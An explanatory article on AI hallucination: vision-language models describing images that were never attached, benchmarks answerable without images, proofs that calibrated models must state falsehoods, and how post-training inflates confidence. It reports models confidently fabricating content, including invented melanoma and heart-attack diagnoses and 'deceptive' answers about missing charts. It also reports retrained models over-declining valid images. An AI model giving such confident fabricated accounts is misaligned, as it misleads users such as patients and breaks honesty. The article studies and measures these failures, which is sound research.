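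For example, when they asked for the number on a licence plate without attaching a photo, Gemini 3 Pro replied that it was a Texas plate reading BYR 3342. When they asked what tissue an unattached microscope slide showed, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle, each with the structures a textbook would list. As with DeepSeek-V3's birthdays, each reply looks reliable until you compare it with another. Gangwar (2026), in *ChatGPT and Gemini are 'restoring' blank images into creepy, unsettling nightmare-fuel*, reported that both chatbots also produced pictures when people asked them to "restore" an image they had not attached.

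To measure how often mirages occur, Asadi and colleagues wrote Phantom-0, a set of 200 questions about images in 20 categories, from brain scans to paintings. They sent each question without an image and used GPT-5 to check whether the response mentioned the missing image or expressed any uncertainty. A response that did neither counted as a mirage. On average, the models confidently described the missing images more than 60% of the time. The models tested included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, which all date from 2025, so the rate may differ for current models.

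Developers often instruct models to base their statements on the visual evidence, because this improves accuracy when there is an image. When no image was supplied, the same instruction raised most models' mirage rates to between 90% and 100%. The models detected missing images more often in their consumer apps than through programming interfaces, but adding the line "Number of attachments: 1" removed this advantage. That line is false, but a model could receive similar information if an upload failed after the software had registered the file.

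### Invented diagnoses

Asadi and colleagues also told Gemini 3 Pro that an image was attached when none was, and asked for a final diagnosis. They did this 200 times for each of five kinds of image, including chest X-rays and photos of moles. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most common responses, but the model named a disease considerably more often. The diseases included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. A person whose photo of a mole failed to upload could therefore get a skin cancer diagnosis.

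Models do not always report disease when the image is missing. In one of the Phantom-0 examples, GPT-5 reported that a non-existent chest X-ray showed clear lungs. *RadImageNet-VQA* (2025), a benchmark of CT and MRI scans, found that the medical model MedGemma-4B almost always chose "no pathology seen" when it received no scan. The form of the question may explain part of the difference, because a request for a final diagnosis suggests that there is something to diagnose, while a list of options that includes "no pathology seen" offers an easy default.

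### Benchmark scores without images

Mirages can also be correct. Asadi and colleagues ran four models on six widely used benchmarks, with and without the images or videos. Without them, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. The share ranged from 60% to 99% across benchmarks and was generally highest on the medical ones.

These percentages include lucky guesses. A model that gets 75% of yes/no questions right with images, and guesses at random without them, keeps two thirds of its accuracy. MedXpertQA-MM, a set of 2,000 medical questions, offers five options per question, so random guessing would score 20%. GPT-5.1 scored 65.5% with the images and 43.9% without them, so it kept 67% of its total accuracy but 52% of its accuracy above chance. Even 52% is a lot for a test of how well models understand medical images, although some of it may be legitimate, since a written description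 of a case can narrow down the diagnosis.

The most extreme result came from ReXVQA, a collection of about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on chest X-rays. Asadi and colleagues took Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model that can't process images, and trained it on 100,000 of the public questions and answers. On unseen test questions, it beat every leading vision-language model, and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote explanations that referred to details of the X-rays, and some of these explanations were indistinguishable from the reference ones.

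This model has no information about a particular patient's lungs beyond what is in the question. It must have learned regularities in the benchmark, such as which kinds of answer tend to be right for which kinds of question. The radiologists presumably had not studied 100,000 of these questions first, so the comparison shows how predictable the benchmark is, not whether a model can read X-rays better than a doctor.

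### Why accuracy falls when a model knows it is guessing

When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that they had removed the image and asked for its best guess, it was less accurate on all three benchmarks they tried than when they removed the image without telling it. On MMMU-Pro, it did worse in 23 subjects, better in 5 and equally well in 2. If models answer from the text, telling them that the image is missing should make no difference.

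Asadi and colleagues think that when a model is told the image is missing, it reasons cautiously from obvious clues in the question. Otherwise, they think, it treats the question as an ordinary test item and also uses less obvious patterns, including some it learned from similar benchmark questions. Gemini 3 Pro's scores without images were higher when the prompt named the benchmark, which supports this explanation. A language model's probabilities depend on its whole input, so adding a sentence that makes a question look less like those in its training data could reduce the influence of patterns it learned from them.

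The evidence for two separate ways of working is thin. The comparison involved only one model, and the added instruction also asked it to write down its reasons, which could have changed its answers too. Whatever the cause, removing questions that a model can guess will leave in some that it can answer without being told to guess. MMMU-Pro filtered out questions that text-only models could solve, yet GPT-5.1 answered 48% of the remaining ones correctly without the images.

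Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, suggest a different division, in which models sometimes answer directly from the text and sometimes build a false internal representation of an image and answer from that. They looked for signs of this when an image was present, labelling a response as mirage-like if the model gave nearly the same response without the image. Simple probes of two models' internal activity identified these responses with 72% to 75% accuracy on radiology questions and 58% to 65% on MMMU-Pro, where guessing would give 50%. The activity therefore contains some information about whether a response is mirage-like, but this doesn't establish that the model has formed a false image, because a model that reads a normal X-ray correctly could also give the same answer without it. Ben-Levi and colleagues leave a causal test to future work.

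### What ignoring the image costs in training

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) traces mirages to two features of ordinary training. The first is that a model can ignore the image and still have a low loss.

Let *Q* be the question, *V* the image and *A* the correct answer. Since matching the frequencies in the examples minimises cross-entropy, the best possible model that uses the image predicts $p(A \mid Q,V)$. Its average loss is the entropy $H(A \mid Q,V)$, which is the uncertainty about the answer that remains when both the question and the image are known. The best model that ignores the image predicts $p(A \mid Q)$, the frequency of each answer given only the question, and its average loss is $H(A \mid Q)$. The difference is the cost of ignoring the image:

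$$H(A \mid Q) - H(A \mid Q,V) = I(A;V \mid Q)$$

The term on the right, the conditional mutual information, measures how much information the image adds about the answer once the question is known.

Suppose the answer to a yes/no question is "yes" in 90% of the training examples, and the image always settles it. Then $H(A \mid Q,V)$ is zero, and the cost of ignoring the image is

$$-0.9 \log_2 0.9 - 0.1 \log_2 0.1 = 0.47 \text{ bits}$$

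(Logarithms to base 2 give bits. The natural logarithms used for the losses of the clothing and animal classifiers would give 0.33.) The loss falls to 0.08 bits if 99% of the answers are "yes", and rises to 1 bit if the answers are evenly split.

More data of the same kind doesn't change the penalty for ignoring the image. But if that penalty is above zero, the best possible model still uses the image, so the formula alone doesn't explain why a real model would ignore it. Ahmed and colleagues argue that the order of learning matters. The language model is already good at predicting answers from text when training with images begins, so its remaining errors provide little signal for learning from the image. This is another case of gradient starvation, with the text in place of the ground.

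The incentive to use images also varies between subjects. In the ten domains that Ahmed and colleagues studied, from chest X-rays to documents, images raised accuracy by 1 to 77 percentage points. A model trained on all of them therefore gains much more accuracy from learning to use images in some domains than in others.

### Missing images never occur in training

A model that uses images well could still invent one when none is supplied. Ahmed and colleagues identify a second cause, which is that ordinary training examples always include the right image. The loss therefore never depends on how the model responds to a missing or unrelated image, so the model never learns to decline.

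They suggest that the model then behaves as if it had filled in the image from the question. Its answer would be an average over the images that usually accompany such a question:

$$p(a \mid q, \text{no image}) = \int p(a \mid q,v)\, \hat{p}(v \mid q)\, dv$$

Here $\hat{p}(v \mid q)$ is the probability, estimated from the training data, that image *v* accompanies question *q*. Suppose half of the mole photos that came with a request for a diagnosis showed melanoma. A model without a photo would then answer "melanoma" with a probability of 50%, although very few moles are cancerous. This could explain the invented diseases, because people tend to collect and ask about medical images that show something abnormal. MedGemma's tendency to answer "no pathology seen" could also fit if normal scans were common in its training data. Because the idea can fit opposite results, it is hard to test without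 knowing what the data contained. Ahmed and colleagues also present the averaging as an assumption, not as something they observed inside a model.

They do have evidence that ordinary training makes mirages more common. They tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, with blank images and images unrelated to the question. It answered as if the image were the right one in 44.7% of cases. After further training on questions with only the correct images, the rate rose to 96.4%. Some of this increase may come from learning to give short answers, since just telling the original model to answer directly raised the rate to 89.9%.

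### Training models to decline

The remedy is to include such images in training. Ahmed and colleagues first trained the projector between the image encoder and the language model to match questions with the right images. They then trained the language model on 3,000 questions, each of which appeared four times:

- With the correct image, where the target was the correct answer.
- With a blank image, where the target was to decline.
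- With a wrong image of the same kind, such as another patient's X-ray, where the target was also to decline.
- With an image from a different domain, where the target was again to decline.

They applied this to ten open models, repeating it with different random seeds for three of them, and tested the models on 1,000 new questions. The models produced mirages for 45.0% to 88.2% of the blank and wrong images before training, and for 2.9% to 18.1% afterwards. These rates are probably too high, because human reviewers agreed with only about 60% of the automated judge's mirage labels.

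After this training, however, models sometimes declined to answer even when they had the right image. Across four training runs, Qwen2.5-VL-7B declined for between 3.5% and 25.0% of valid images, compared with 2.6% before training, though its accuracy on valid images stayed roughly the same. In one run of another model, InternVL3-8B, the mirage rate was only 2.9%, but the model declined for 44.3% of valid images and its accuracy fell from 52.9% to 35.9%.

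Wrong images of the same kind were the hardest. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the mirage rate fell from 73.9% to 0.4% on blank images but only from 37.5% to 24.4% on these wrong images. A model can recognise a black rectangle without reading the question, but to notice that an X-ray doesn't match the question, it has to look at the X-ray's details. In a hospital, scans from the wrong patient may therefore remain a problem even after the model handles missing scans correctly.

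Further experiments suggest that mirages come more from a lack of training examples with missing or wrong images than from the small penalty for ignoring the image. Training only the projector raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's mirage rate to 72.6%, while training only the language model on the four kinds of example worked about as well as training both. Teaching the model to decline unanswerable questions about valid images left the rate at 77.3%. Training on blank images alone eliminated mirages for blank images, but the rate for wrong images was still 91.6%. The model seems to learn to decline only for roughly the kinds of faulty input it was trained on.

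OpenAI has used a similar remedy. According to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company removed images and other important content from some requests during training and rewarded the model for admitting that it couldn't complete the task. It then tested the model on questions about scientific charts with the charts removed. The reasoning version of GPT-5 gave deceptive answers 9% of the time, compared with 87% for the older o3. GPT-5 still produced mirages on Phantom-0.

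The improvement was also fragile. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the failure rate on the chart questions rose from about 34% for GPT-5.1 to 54% for GPT-5.2, and to 88.8% when the prompt set strict output requirements. A model told to answer with only a whole number, for example, can't mention the missing chart without breaking that instruction. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 prioritized such instructions.

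### Benchmark scores as evidence of sight

A model can score highly on questions about images without seeing them, as the text-only radiology model shows. Better-designed benchmarks reduce this problem. *NeuroQA* (2026), a test on brain scans, balanced the yes and no answers and removed question patterns that gave away the answer. Text-only accuracy fell to 44.6%, 5.1 points above random guessing. *MedQA-MM* (2026) estimates how much of a score requires no image by using language models trained to guess, one of them from the answer options alone.

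Asadi and colleagues propose cleaning existing benchmarks by removing every question that any of the models under comparison can answer without its image. This left about a quarter of the questions on three benchmarks. On MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark with five answer options, GPT-5.1's accuracy with images fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, and two Gemini models scored 22.1% and 23.2%. These scores are about what random guessing would give (20%). The method also removes questions that a model could have answered from the image, so they recommend using the new scores only to compare the models involved.

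A model's score without images also doesn't show whether it uses images when it has them. A doctor might guess a diagnosis correctly from a patient's history and still examine the scan carefully. A more direct test is to change the image and see whether the answer changes. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tried this on 100 pathology questions with a model trained only on text, which got 65% right with shuffled images and 56% with the correct ones.

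Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, ran a larger test with 2,548 yes/no questions. They kept each question but swapped the X-ray for one from another patient, for whom the right answer was the opposite. One medical model, LLaVA-Med-7B, answered "yes" to everything. Three of the five vision-language models clearly used the X-rays, but after the swap they still repeated about half of their originally correct answers, which were now wrong.

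Ordinary accuracy scores hid much of this. A language model that received no X-rays answered 55.3% of the questions correctly, a higher score than two of the vision-language models achieved. On a group of questions whose answer was always "yes", it scored 91.8%, higher than any of the three models that used the X-rays. On questions that needed the image, the best vision-language model was ahead by only 10.4 points. Lotfinia and colleagues also gave radiologists 200 cases, balanced between "yes" and "no" answers. Two of them scored 86% and 82%, while the AI systems scored between 50% and 73%. This result is very different from the one on ReXVQA.

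Lotfinia and colleagues then blacked out the part of the X-ray that a radiologist had marked as showing the finding. Some of the models' correct answers changed, so they had depended on that part, and others stayed the same. The models had been no more confident in the answers that changed than in those that stayed the same, so their confidence would not help a doctor tell which answers depended on the marked part.

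## Why language models guess instead of saying they do not know

The vision-language models in Ahmed and colleagues' study learned to decline to answer only after being retrained on examples of doing so. Language models see such examples from the start, because people sometimes write "I don't know", but the models still tend to guess. For example, DeepSeek-V3 gave three birthdays for Adam Tauman Kalai. In *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, their notes on a lecture by Kalai, Horokh and Rizzo (2026) report that Claude Sonnet 4 expanded the abbreviation PGGB as "Post Graduate Guidance Bureau", which doesn't exist.

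Researchers call plausible falsehoods like these hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues trace them to pretraining, which produces base models that inevitably state some falsehoods, and to the usual way of grading models, which then rewards guessing.

### Writing true statements and recognising them

A model that writes only true statements has, in effect, sorted everything it might have written into true and false. Kalai and colleagues turn this observation into a lower limit on a base model's error rate. They use the model as a classifier, which accepts a statement as true if the model's probability of writing it is above a threshold. They then imagine testing this classifier on a mixture, half of it true statements from the training distribution and half of it false statements picked at random. The two error rates are related by

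$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2 \times \text{err}_{\text{class}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here err is the share of false statements in what the model writes, and err<sub>class</sub> is the classifier's error rate. |V| and |E| are the numbers of true and false statements the model could plausibly write, and the threshold is 1/|E|. The last term, δ, measures a kind of miscalibration: the difference between the total probability the model gives to the accepted statements and the total the training distribution gives them.

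Suppose the training distribution consists of the birthdays of 100 people, all mentioned equally often. Each person has 365 possible birthdays, so there are 100 true statements and 36,400 false ones. The model has seen 80 of the birthdays and knows only the names of the other 20 people. Its best strategy is to give each known birthday a probability of 1% and spread the remaining 20% evenly over the 7,300 possible statements about the other people. Each of those statements gets 0.00274%, just below the threshold of 0.00275%.

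The classifier therefore accepts the 80 birthdays it has seen and rejects everything else, including 20 true statements. Those 20 are a fifth of the true statements, which make up half the test, so the classifier's error rate is 10%. The model and the training distribution both assign 80% probability to the accepted statements, so δ is zero. The formula gives a lower bound of 19.7% on the share of the model's statements that are false. The actual figure is 19.9%, because a random date for one of the 20 people is wrong 364 times out of 365.

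The proof considers the classifier's two kinds of mistake separately: accepting false statements and rejecting true ones. Every false statement it accepts has a probability above 1/|E| under the model, so if it accepts many falsehoods, the model also generates many. If it rejects true statements, the training distribution gives some probability to the rejected statements as a group, and when δ is small the model must give that group about as much. Each rejected statement has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the true ones account for at most |V|/|E| of the group's probability, and the rest goes to false ones.

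This argument does not depend on transformers or on predicting one token at a time. It also covers errors that don't come from missing facts. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK". The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and correctly counted one, so Kalai and colleagues attribute DeepSeek-V3's errors mainly to the model being poorly suited to the task.

### The singleton rate

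Nobody can count the facts that a training set lacks, but a method that goes back to Alan Turing estimates how often they come up. It uses the share of observations that occur exactly once. If we remove one statement at random from a training set of 1,000, the remaining 999 lack its fact only if the removed statement was the sole mention. If 200 of the 1,000 statements are sole mentions, the next new statement has about a 20% chance of containing a fact that the training set lacks.

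Kalai and colleagues call this share the singleton rate. For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, they prove that with a probability of at least 99%

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{singleton rate} - \frac{2}{|E|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where *N* is the number of training examples and |E| is now the number of wrong answers to each question, or 364 for a birthday. The second term is about half a percentage point. The third is 12 points for a million examples and half a point for a billion, so the result says little about small datasets. With a singleton rate of 20%, a well-trained base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. They also describe a calibrated model whose error rate is hardly higher than the singleton rate, so the limit is close to exact.

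The singleton rate is a share of mentions rather than of people. If 200 people have one mention each and eight celebrities have a hundred each, 96% of the people are singletons but the singleton rate is 20%. The error rate likewise applies when each person comes up in questions as often as in the training text. Someone who asks mainly about obscure people will see more errors.

The proof also assumes that every training statement is true and that each fact has only one wording. Kalai and colleagues point out that error rates could be even higher without these assumptions. A more restrictive assumption is that the answers are random and unrelated to one another, so a model cannot work out a missing answer by reasoning.

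Kalai and Vempala (2024) proved an earlier version of the result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. Their example is a post saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. If half of such posts are the only record of the event they describe, about half of the similar posts that a calibrated model writes should be false. The result does not cover arithmetic, because a model can learn the rules, or the titles of books and articles, which usually appear in many places. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to invent references, although this is one of the best-known failures, and suggest that models may lack the capacity to store them all. The singleton rate therefore explains only some hallucinations.

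### Why a calibrated model states falsehoods

A well-calibrated model can still make false statements. In the birthday example, the model gives each date a probability of 1/365 for an unknown person, which matches the chance that the date is right. The error arises when the model has to write an answer, because it picks one date and leaves out the probability.

The model could avoid errors by never mentioning the 20 unknown people. It would then give 100% of its probability to statements that make up 80% of the training distribution, so δ would be 20 percentage points and the formula would allow an error rate of zero. But the model would give a fifth of new statements a probability of zero, which makes the cross-entropy loss infinite. Even a smaller imbalance raises the loss. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the slope of the loss when the probabilities of all accepted statements are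 scaled up or down together. Long training should therefore bring δ close to zero, for the same reason that Nakkiran and colleagues expect base models to be calibrated.

Saying "I don't know" would also avoid errors, but a base model learns to say it about as often as the phrase appears in its training text, and people mostly write about birthdays they know. When writers do admit ignorance, the gaps in their knowledge are a poor guide to what the model hasn't learned. Kalai and Vempala note that training text rarely contains a sentence that starts to state a fact and then breaks off to admit ignorance.

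Not every language model has to hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that answers questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but it would predict ordinary text very badly. Post-training can move a model toward saying "I don't know" instead of guessing, because the model no longer has to match the training text.

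### Grading that rewards guessing

Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. Suppose two models each know the answers to 70 of 100 questions and have a 20% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. One admits when it doesn't know and scores 70. The other always guesses and, on average, scores 76 and gives 24 false answers. The second model ranks higher on a leaderboard, so a developer who wants a high ranking has a reason to prefer it.

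Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best response under right-or-wrong grading, whatever the model believes. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to score answers from 1 to 10, and "I don't know" may still score lower under its rubric than a passable answer with invented details. Students have the same incentive to guess in exams, but they also learn outside exams that bluffing can be embarrassing.

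Their proposed remedy is to tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold *t*, and to deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. "I don't know" still scores zero. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score for answering is

$$p - (1-p) \times \frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. For a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3.) An answer with a 50% chance of being right is then worth 0.5 − 0.5 × 3 = −1, while one with a 90% chance is worth 0.6. The model that guessed its way to 76 points would now score 4, and the cautious one would keep its 70.

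Some exams, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT, penalise wrong answers. Hallucination researchers have used penalties too, mostly without stating their size in the question. Kalai and colleagues want each question to state the confidence threshold for answering, because how cautious a model should be depends on it. They also want these thresholds added to the benchmarks that developers already compete on, such as SWE-bench, which tests software repairs. A separate hallucination test would have little influence if every other benchmark still rewarded guessing.

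### How post-training raises confidence

Right-or-wrong grading explains why a model would give an answer it has little confidence in. Many post-trained models are also overconfident in their answers. An early sign of this was that GPT-4 became less calibrated during reinforcement learning. Kalai and Vempala interpret this as a tradeoff in which post-training reduced hallucinations but worsened calibration, although the GPT-4 evidence comes from multiple-choice questions and their theorem is about free-form text.

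*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five open base models with their post-trained versions on 22,267 factual questions. It counted the wrong answers whose tokens had an average probability of at least 95%. These confident errors became 10 to 35 times as common after post-training. The last two columns of the table, calculated from the paper's counts, show how often an answer with at least 95% confidence was wrong.

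| Model | Confident errors, base | Confident errors, post-trained | Confident answers that were wrong, base | Confident answers that were wrong, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 | 1,366 | 3.9% | 24.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 1,768 | 2.6% | 25.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38 | 596 | 2.6% | 10.7% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 56 | 560 | 3.2% | 10.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 | 2,061 | 3.7% | 23.5% |

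The base models' answers at 95% confidence were wrong about 5% of the time. Post-trained models gave two to four times as many answers at this confidence level, which explains part of the increase in errors, but a much larger share of those answers were also wrong.

Asking a model the same question again often doesn't expose these errors. Huang and colleagues took questions that a post-trained model had got confidently wrong and sampled ten more answers to each. For 68.4% of the errors, the same invented answer kept coming back. They also tested a method that measures how much repeated answers differ in meaning. It separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.78 for base models but only 0.51 for post-trained ones, barely better than the 0.5 expected by chance.

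Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) argue in *Know When You're Wrong* that training on rewards makes models overconfident because rewards, unlike cross-entropy, favour putting all the probability on the best-scoring answer. In the reinforcement learning methods PPO and GRPO, each update favours responses whose reward is higher than expected, and they argue that many small updates can put nearly all the probability on one answer.

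A common form of preference training called direct preference optimization, or DPO, has a similar effect. It compares the current model π with the model before this stage, π<sub>ref</sub>, on a preferred response *w* and a rejected one *l*:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(w)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(w)}{\pi(l)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(l)}\right)$$

The function σ converts a gap into a probability, as in the sleeve example, and β controls how strongly the method resists large changes. If raters prefer "shirt" to "T-shirt" in 60% of comparisons for the blurry photos, the loss is lowest when σ gives 60%, so β times the logarithm must equal 0.41. With β at 0.1, a common setting, the logarithm has to be about 4.1, which multiplies the odds of "shirt" by 58. A model that started at 60% for "shirt" ends up 99% confident, while cross-entropy would have left it at 60%.

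Xie and colleagues tested their account on Qwen3-4B, a model already trained with reinforcement learning. They trained it further on seven tasks, using the same data with each method. Supervised fine-tuning, which uses cross-entropy, reduced the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy from 16.3 to 3.4 percentage points, while GRPO and DPO made its confidence less reliable. These results support their account, but the model was tested on the same seven tasks it was fine-tuned on, and the fine-tuning data included practice at judging whether an answer was right. The improvement may not carry over to unfamiliar questions.

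Cross-entropy doesn't guarantee good calibration in post-training, because it teaches the model to match whatever examples developers supply. If nearly all of them are direct, confident answers, the model learns to answer that way. This may explain why supervised fine-tuning on ordinary instruction data narrowed a Llama model's probabilities in a study by Huang and colleagues. Preference training then pushed the model's wrong answers further ahead of the alternatives. Another possible cause of overconfidence, identified by Leng and colleagues (2025) and described in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, is that the reward models that stand in for human raters often favour confident responses whether or not they are correct.

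### Confidence in their own answers

Post-trained models usually run inside a chat template, which marks each piece of text as coming from the user or the assistant. Huang and colleagues removed the template from three models and concluded that changes to the parameters explain most of the overconfidence, but their results are mixed. Removing the template eliminated 47% of the confident errors for Mistral-7B, 59% for Qwen3-8B and 83% for a Llama model. Without it, the models still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as the base models.

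On multiple-choice questions, the template seems to matter less. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* tested six open models on MMLU, a benchmark covering 57 subjects. Post-training raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 percentage points but widened the average gap between confidence and accuracy by 13.1 points. The template widened that gap by only another 2.7 points.

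The same researchers then showed each model a question with one of its four possible answers and asked how confident it was that the answer was correct. They used the same wording but placed the answer either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had given it, or in the user's. Models were more confident when the answer appeared to be their own, by 16 to 27 percentage points on average, depending on how the researchers asked. Because the researchers tried all four answers to every question, the difference can't come from models choosing answers they had good reason to believe.

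This bias is a little surprising because, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note, training on human feedback can also make models adjust their confidence to agree with the user. That should favour answers in the user's turn. The experiment shows that the assistant label matters more in these models, but it doesn't show why. One possible reason is that post-training examples seldom show an assistant doubting an answer it has given.

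### Familiar names

Post-trained models do sometimes decline to answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced part of the mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They broke down the model's internal activity into features, which are patterns that each tend to respond to one recognisable thing, and mapped which features strengthen or suppress others. One group of features, labelled "can't answer", is active by default when a user asks a question. Features that respond to familiar people and things suppress it.

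When a user asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, his name activates the familiarity features, the default refusal switches off and the model answers "basketball". The invented name Michael Batkin doesn't activate them, so the model declines. When the researchers activated the features for a known answer, the model said Batkin played chess. This shows that the features help cause the answer.

A model can recognise a name without knowing the fact it is asked for. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he didn't write. His name was apparently familiar enough to switch off the refusal, even though the model couldn't recall one of his papers. This explanation fits the results of Huang and colleagues, who found that confident errors were most frequent for moderately obscure subjects, whose Wikipedia pages get between 10 and 10,000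 views a month. Models may have seen these names often enough to recognise them but learned few facts about them. However, the evidence for the circuit comes from a single 2024 model, and the tracing method gave its developers a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Objections to the incentive account

Santosh Vempala, who developed the case against right-or-wrong grading with Kalai and colleagues, acknowledged in a December 2025 talk that it is entirely theoretical. They prove that guessing maximises the score but report no experiment in which changing the score made models guess less. Benchmarks also influence training only indirectly, through what developers choose to reward. The default refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku suggests its developer taught it to abstain even though most benchmarks gave no credit for abstaining, and OpenAI rewarded GPT-5 for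 admitting when it couldn't complete a task.

Differences between developers' models also suggest that leaderboards don't fully determine whether a model guesses. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) asked models to match three handwritten answers to their writers' ages and sexes. OpenAI's GPT-4o, from 2024, stated confidence 60 percentage points higher than its accuracy. The difference was 1 point for GPT-5.6 Sol, which sometimes refused to guess, and 65 points for DeepSeek V4, another recent model, which never refused. The study used only three texts, so it can't show how large such differences are in general.

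Better scoring would also do little for a model whose confidence is wrong. Suppose a model is 95% confident in a set of answers of which 60% are right. With a threshold of 75%, the model would give every answer and lose an average of 0.6 points on each. Developers would have to correct the confidence as well, perhaps by rewarding accurate confidence. However, *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found that badly designed rewards lowered accuracy, mostly on harder questions.

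Better models will not eliminate hallucinations through greater knowledge or web search alone, Kalai and colleagues argue in a summary for OpenAI's website. Accuracy will never reach 100%, they write, because some questions have no available answer. Search reduces hallucinations, but right-or-wrong grading still rewards guessing when the search fails.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" concedes that dividing responses into right, wrong and "I don't know" is crude. A biography with one wrong date counts as an error, just like one that is invented throughout. A model can also express doubt by asking a question, leaving out a detail or hedging, such as by replying "sometime in autumn" instead of naming a day. The paper argues that the three categories are still better than just right and wrong, because they at least give the model a reason to admit that it doesn't know.

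## How calibration is measured and how current models score

Asking a model to answer only when it is more than 75% confident doesn't help unless its confidence is accurate. Researchers measure that accuracy with several scores, because no single one covers both calibration and the ability to rank correct answers above incorrect ones. A recent study of a model that forecast its own success in mathematics shows how these scores work.

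### Forecasting success on open conjectures

In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a field that uses calculus to study curved shapes. Half had to be little known and half moderately well known, and the model had to estimate its chance of settling each one at 50% or more. It then stated a probability of success for every conjecture. Between 12 August and 1 September 2026, copies of the model tried to prove or disprove the conjectures, using web search and calculation software.

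The researchers excluded thirteen conjectures from the analysis. Eight were already solved when the model made its forecasts, including two it had solved itself while compiling the list, and five were badly worded. For the other 87, the model's average forecast was 61.7%, or about 54 solutions. It solved nine (10.3%), with computer-checked proofs.

### Calibration error

The usual first step is to sort the forecasts into bands:

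| Stated chance of success | Problems | Average forecast | Solved | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 (4.8%) | 47.7 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 (5.3%) | 56.8 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 (17.6%) | 54.8 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 (37.5%) | 45.0 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 (0%) | 90.0 |

A reliability diagram plots the share of successes in each band against the average confidence. If a forecaster is perfectly calibrated, every point lies on the diagonal. Here all five points are far below it, so the model was overconfident in every band.

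Expected calibration error, or ECE, reduces the diagram to one number, the average gap weighted by the number of answers in each band:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\text{conf}_b - \text{acc}_b\right|$$

Band *b* has $n_b$ of the *N* answers, with an average confidence of $\text{conf}_b$ and a share of right answers of $\text{acc}_b$. For the conjectures, this gives

$$\frac{42 \times 47.7 + 19 \times 56.8 + 17 \times 54.8 + 8 \times 45.0 + 1 \times 90.0}{87} = 51.3 \text{ points}$$

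or 0.513. Because every band errs in the same direction, the result is simply the difference between the average forecast and the share of problems solved.

The expected calibration error (ECE) usually depends on where the confidence bands begin and end. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 81% confidence, of which 71 are right, and another 100 at 89%, of which 99 are right. In a single band from 80% to 90%, the average confidence is 85% and 85% of the answers are right, so the ECE is zero. With bands half as wide, the ECE is 0.10. A very narrow band may contain only one answer. At 90% confidence, that answer produces a gap of 10 points if it is right and 90 if it is wrong, however good the forecast was.

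ECE doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, so researchers often also report the signed difference between confidence and accuracy. A low ECE doesn't make confidence useful either, since Dawid's constant forecast of rain has an ECE of zero.

### The Brier score

The Brier score needs no bands. It is the average squared difference between the forecast $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure:

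$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2$$

GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra had a Brier score of 0.351, where lower is better. A forecast of 50% for every problem would have scored 0.25, because the squared error is 0.5² whether the attempt succeeds or fails. A forecast of 60% has a squared error of 0.16 if the attempt succeeds and 0.36 if it fails, and 78 of the 87 attempts failed. The model never forecast less than 50%, so each of those failures had a squared error of at least 0.25.

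Like cross-entropy, the Brier score is strictly proper. If the true chance of success is *q* and the forecast is *p*, the expected score is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The first term on the right is the penalty for a wrong probability, and it is zero when *p* equals *q*. The second comes from the outcome being unpredictable. Someone who said 10.3% for every conjecture would have scored 0.093, all of it from the second term. Someone who said 61.7% every time would have scored 0.356, only slightly worse than the model.

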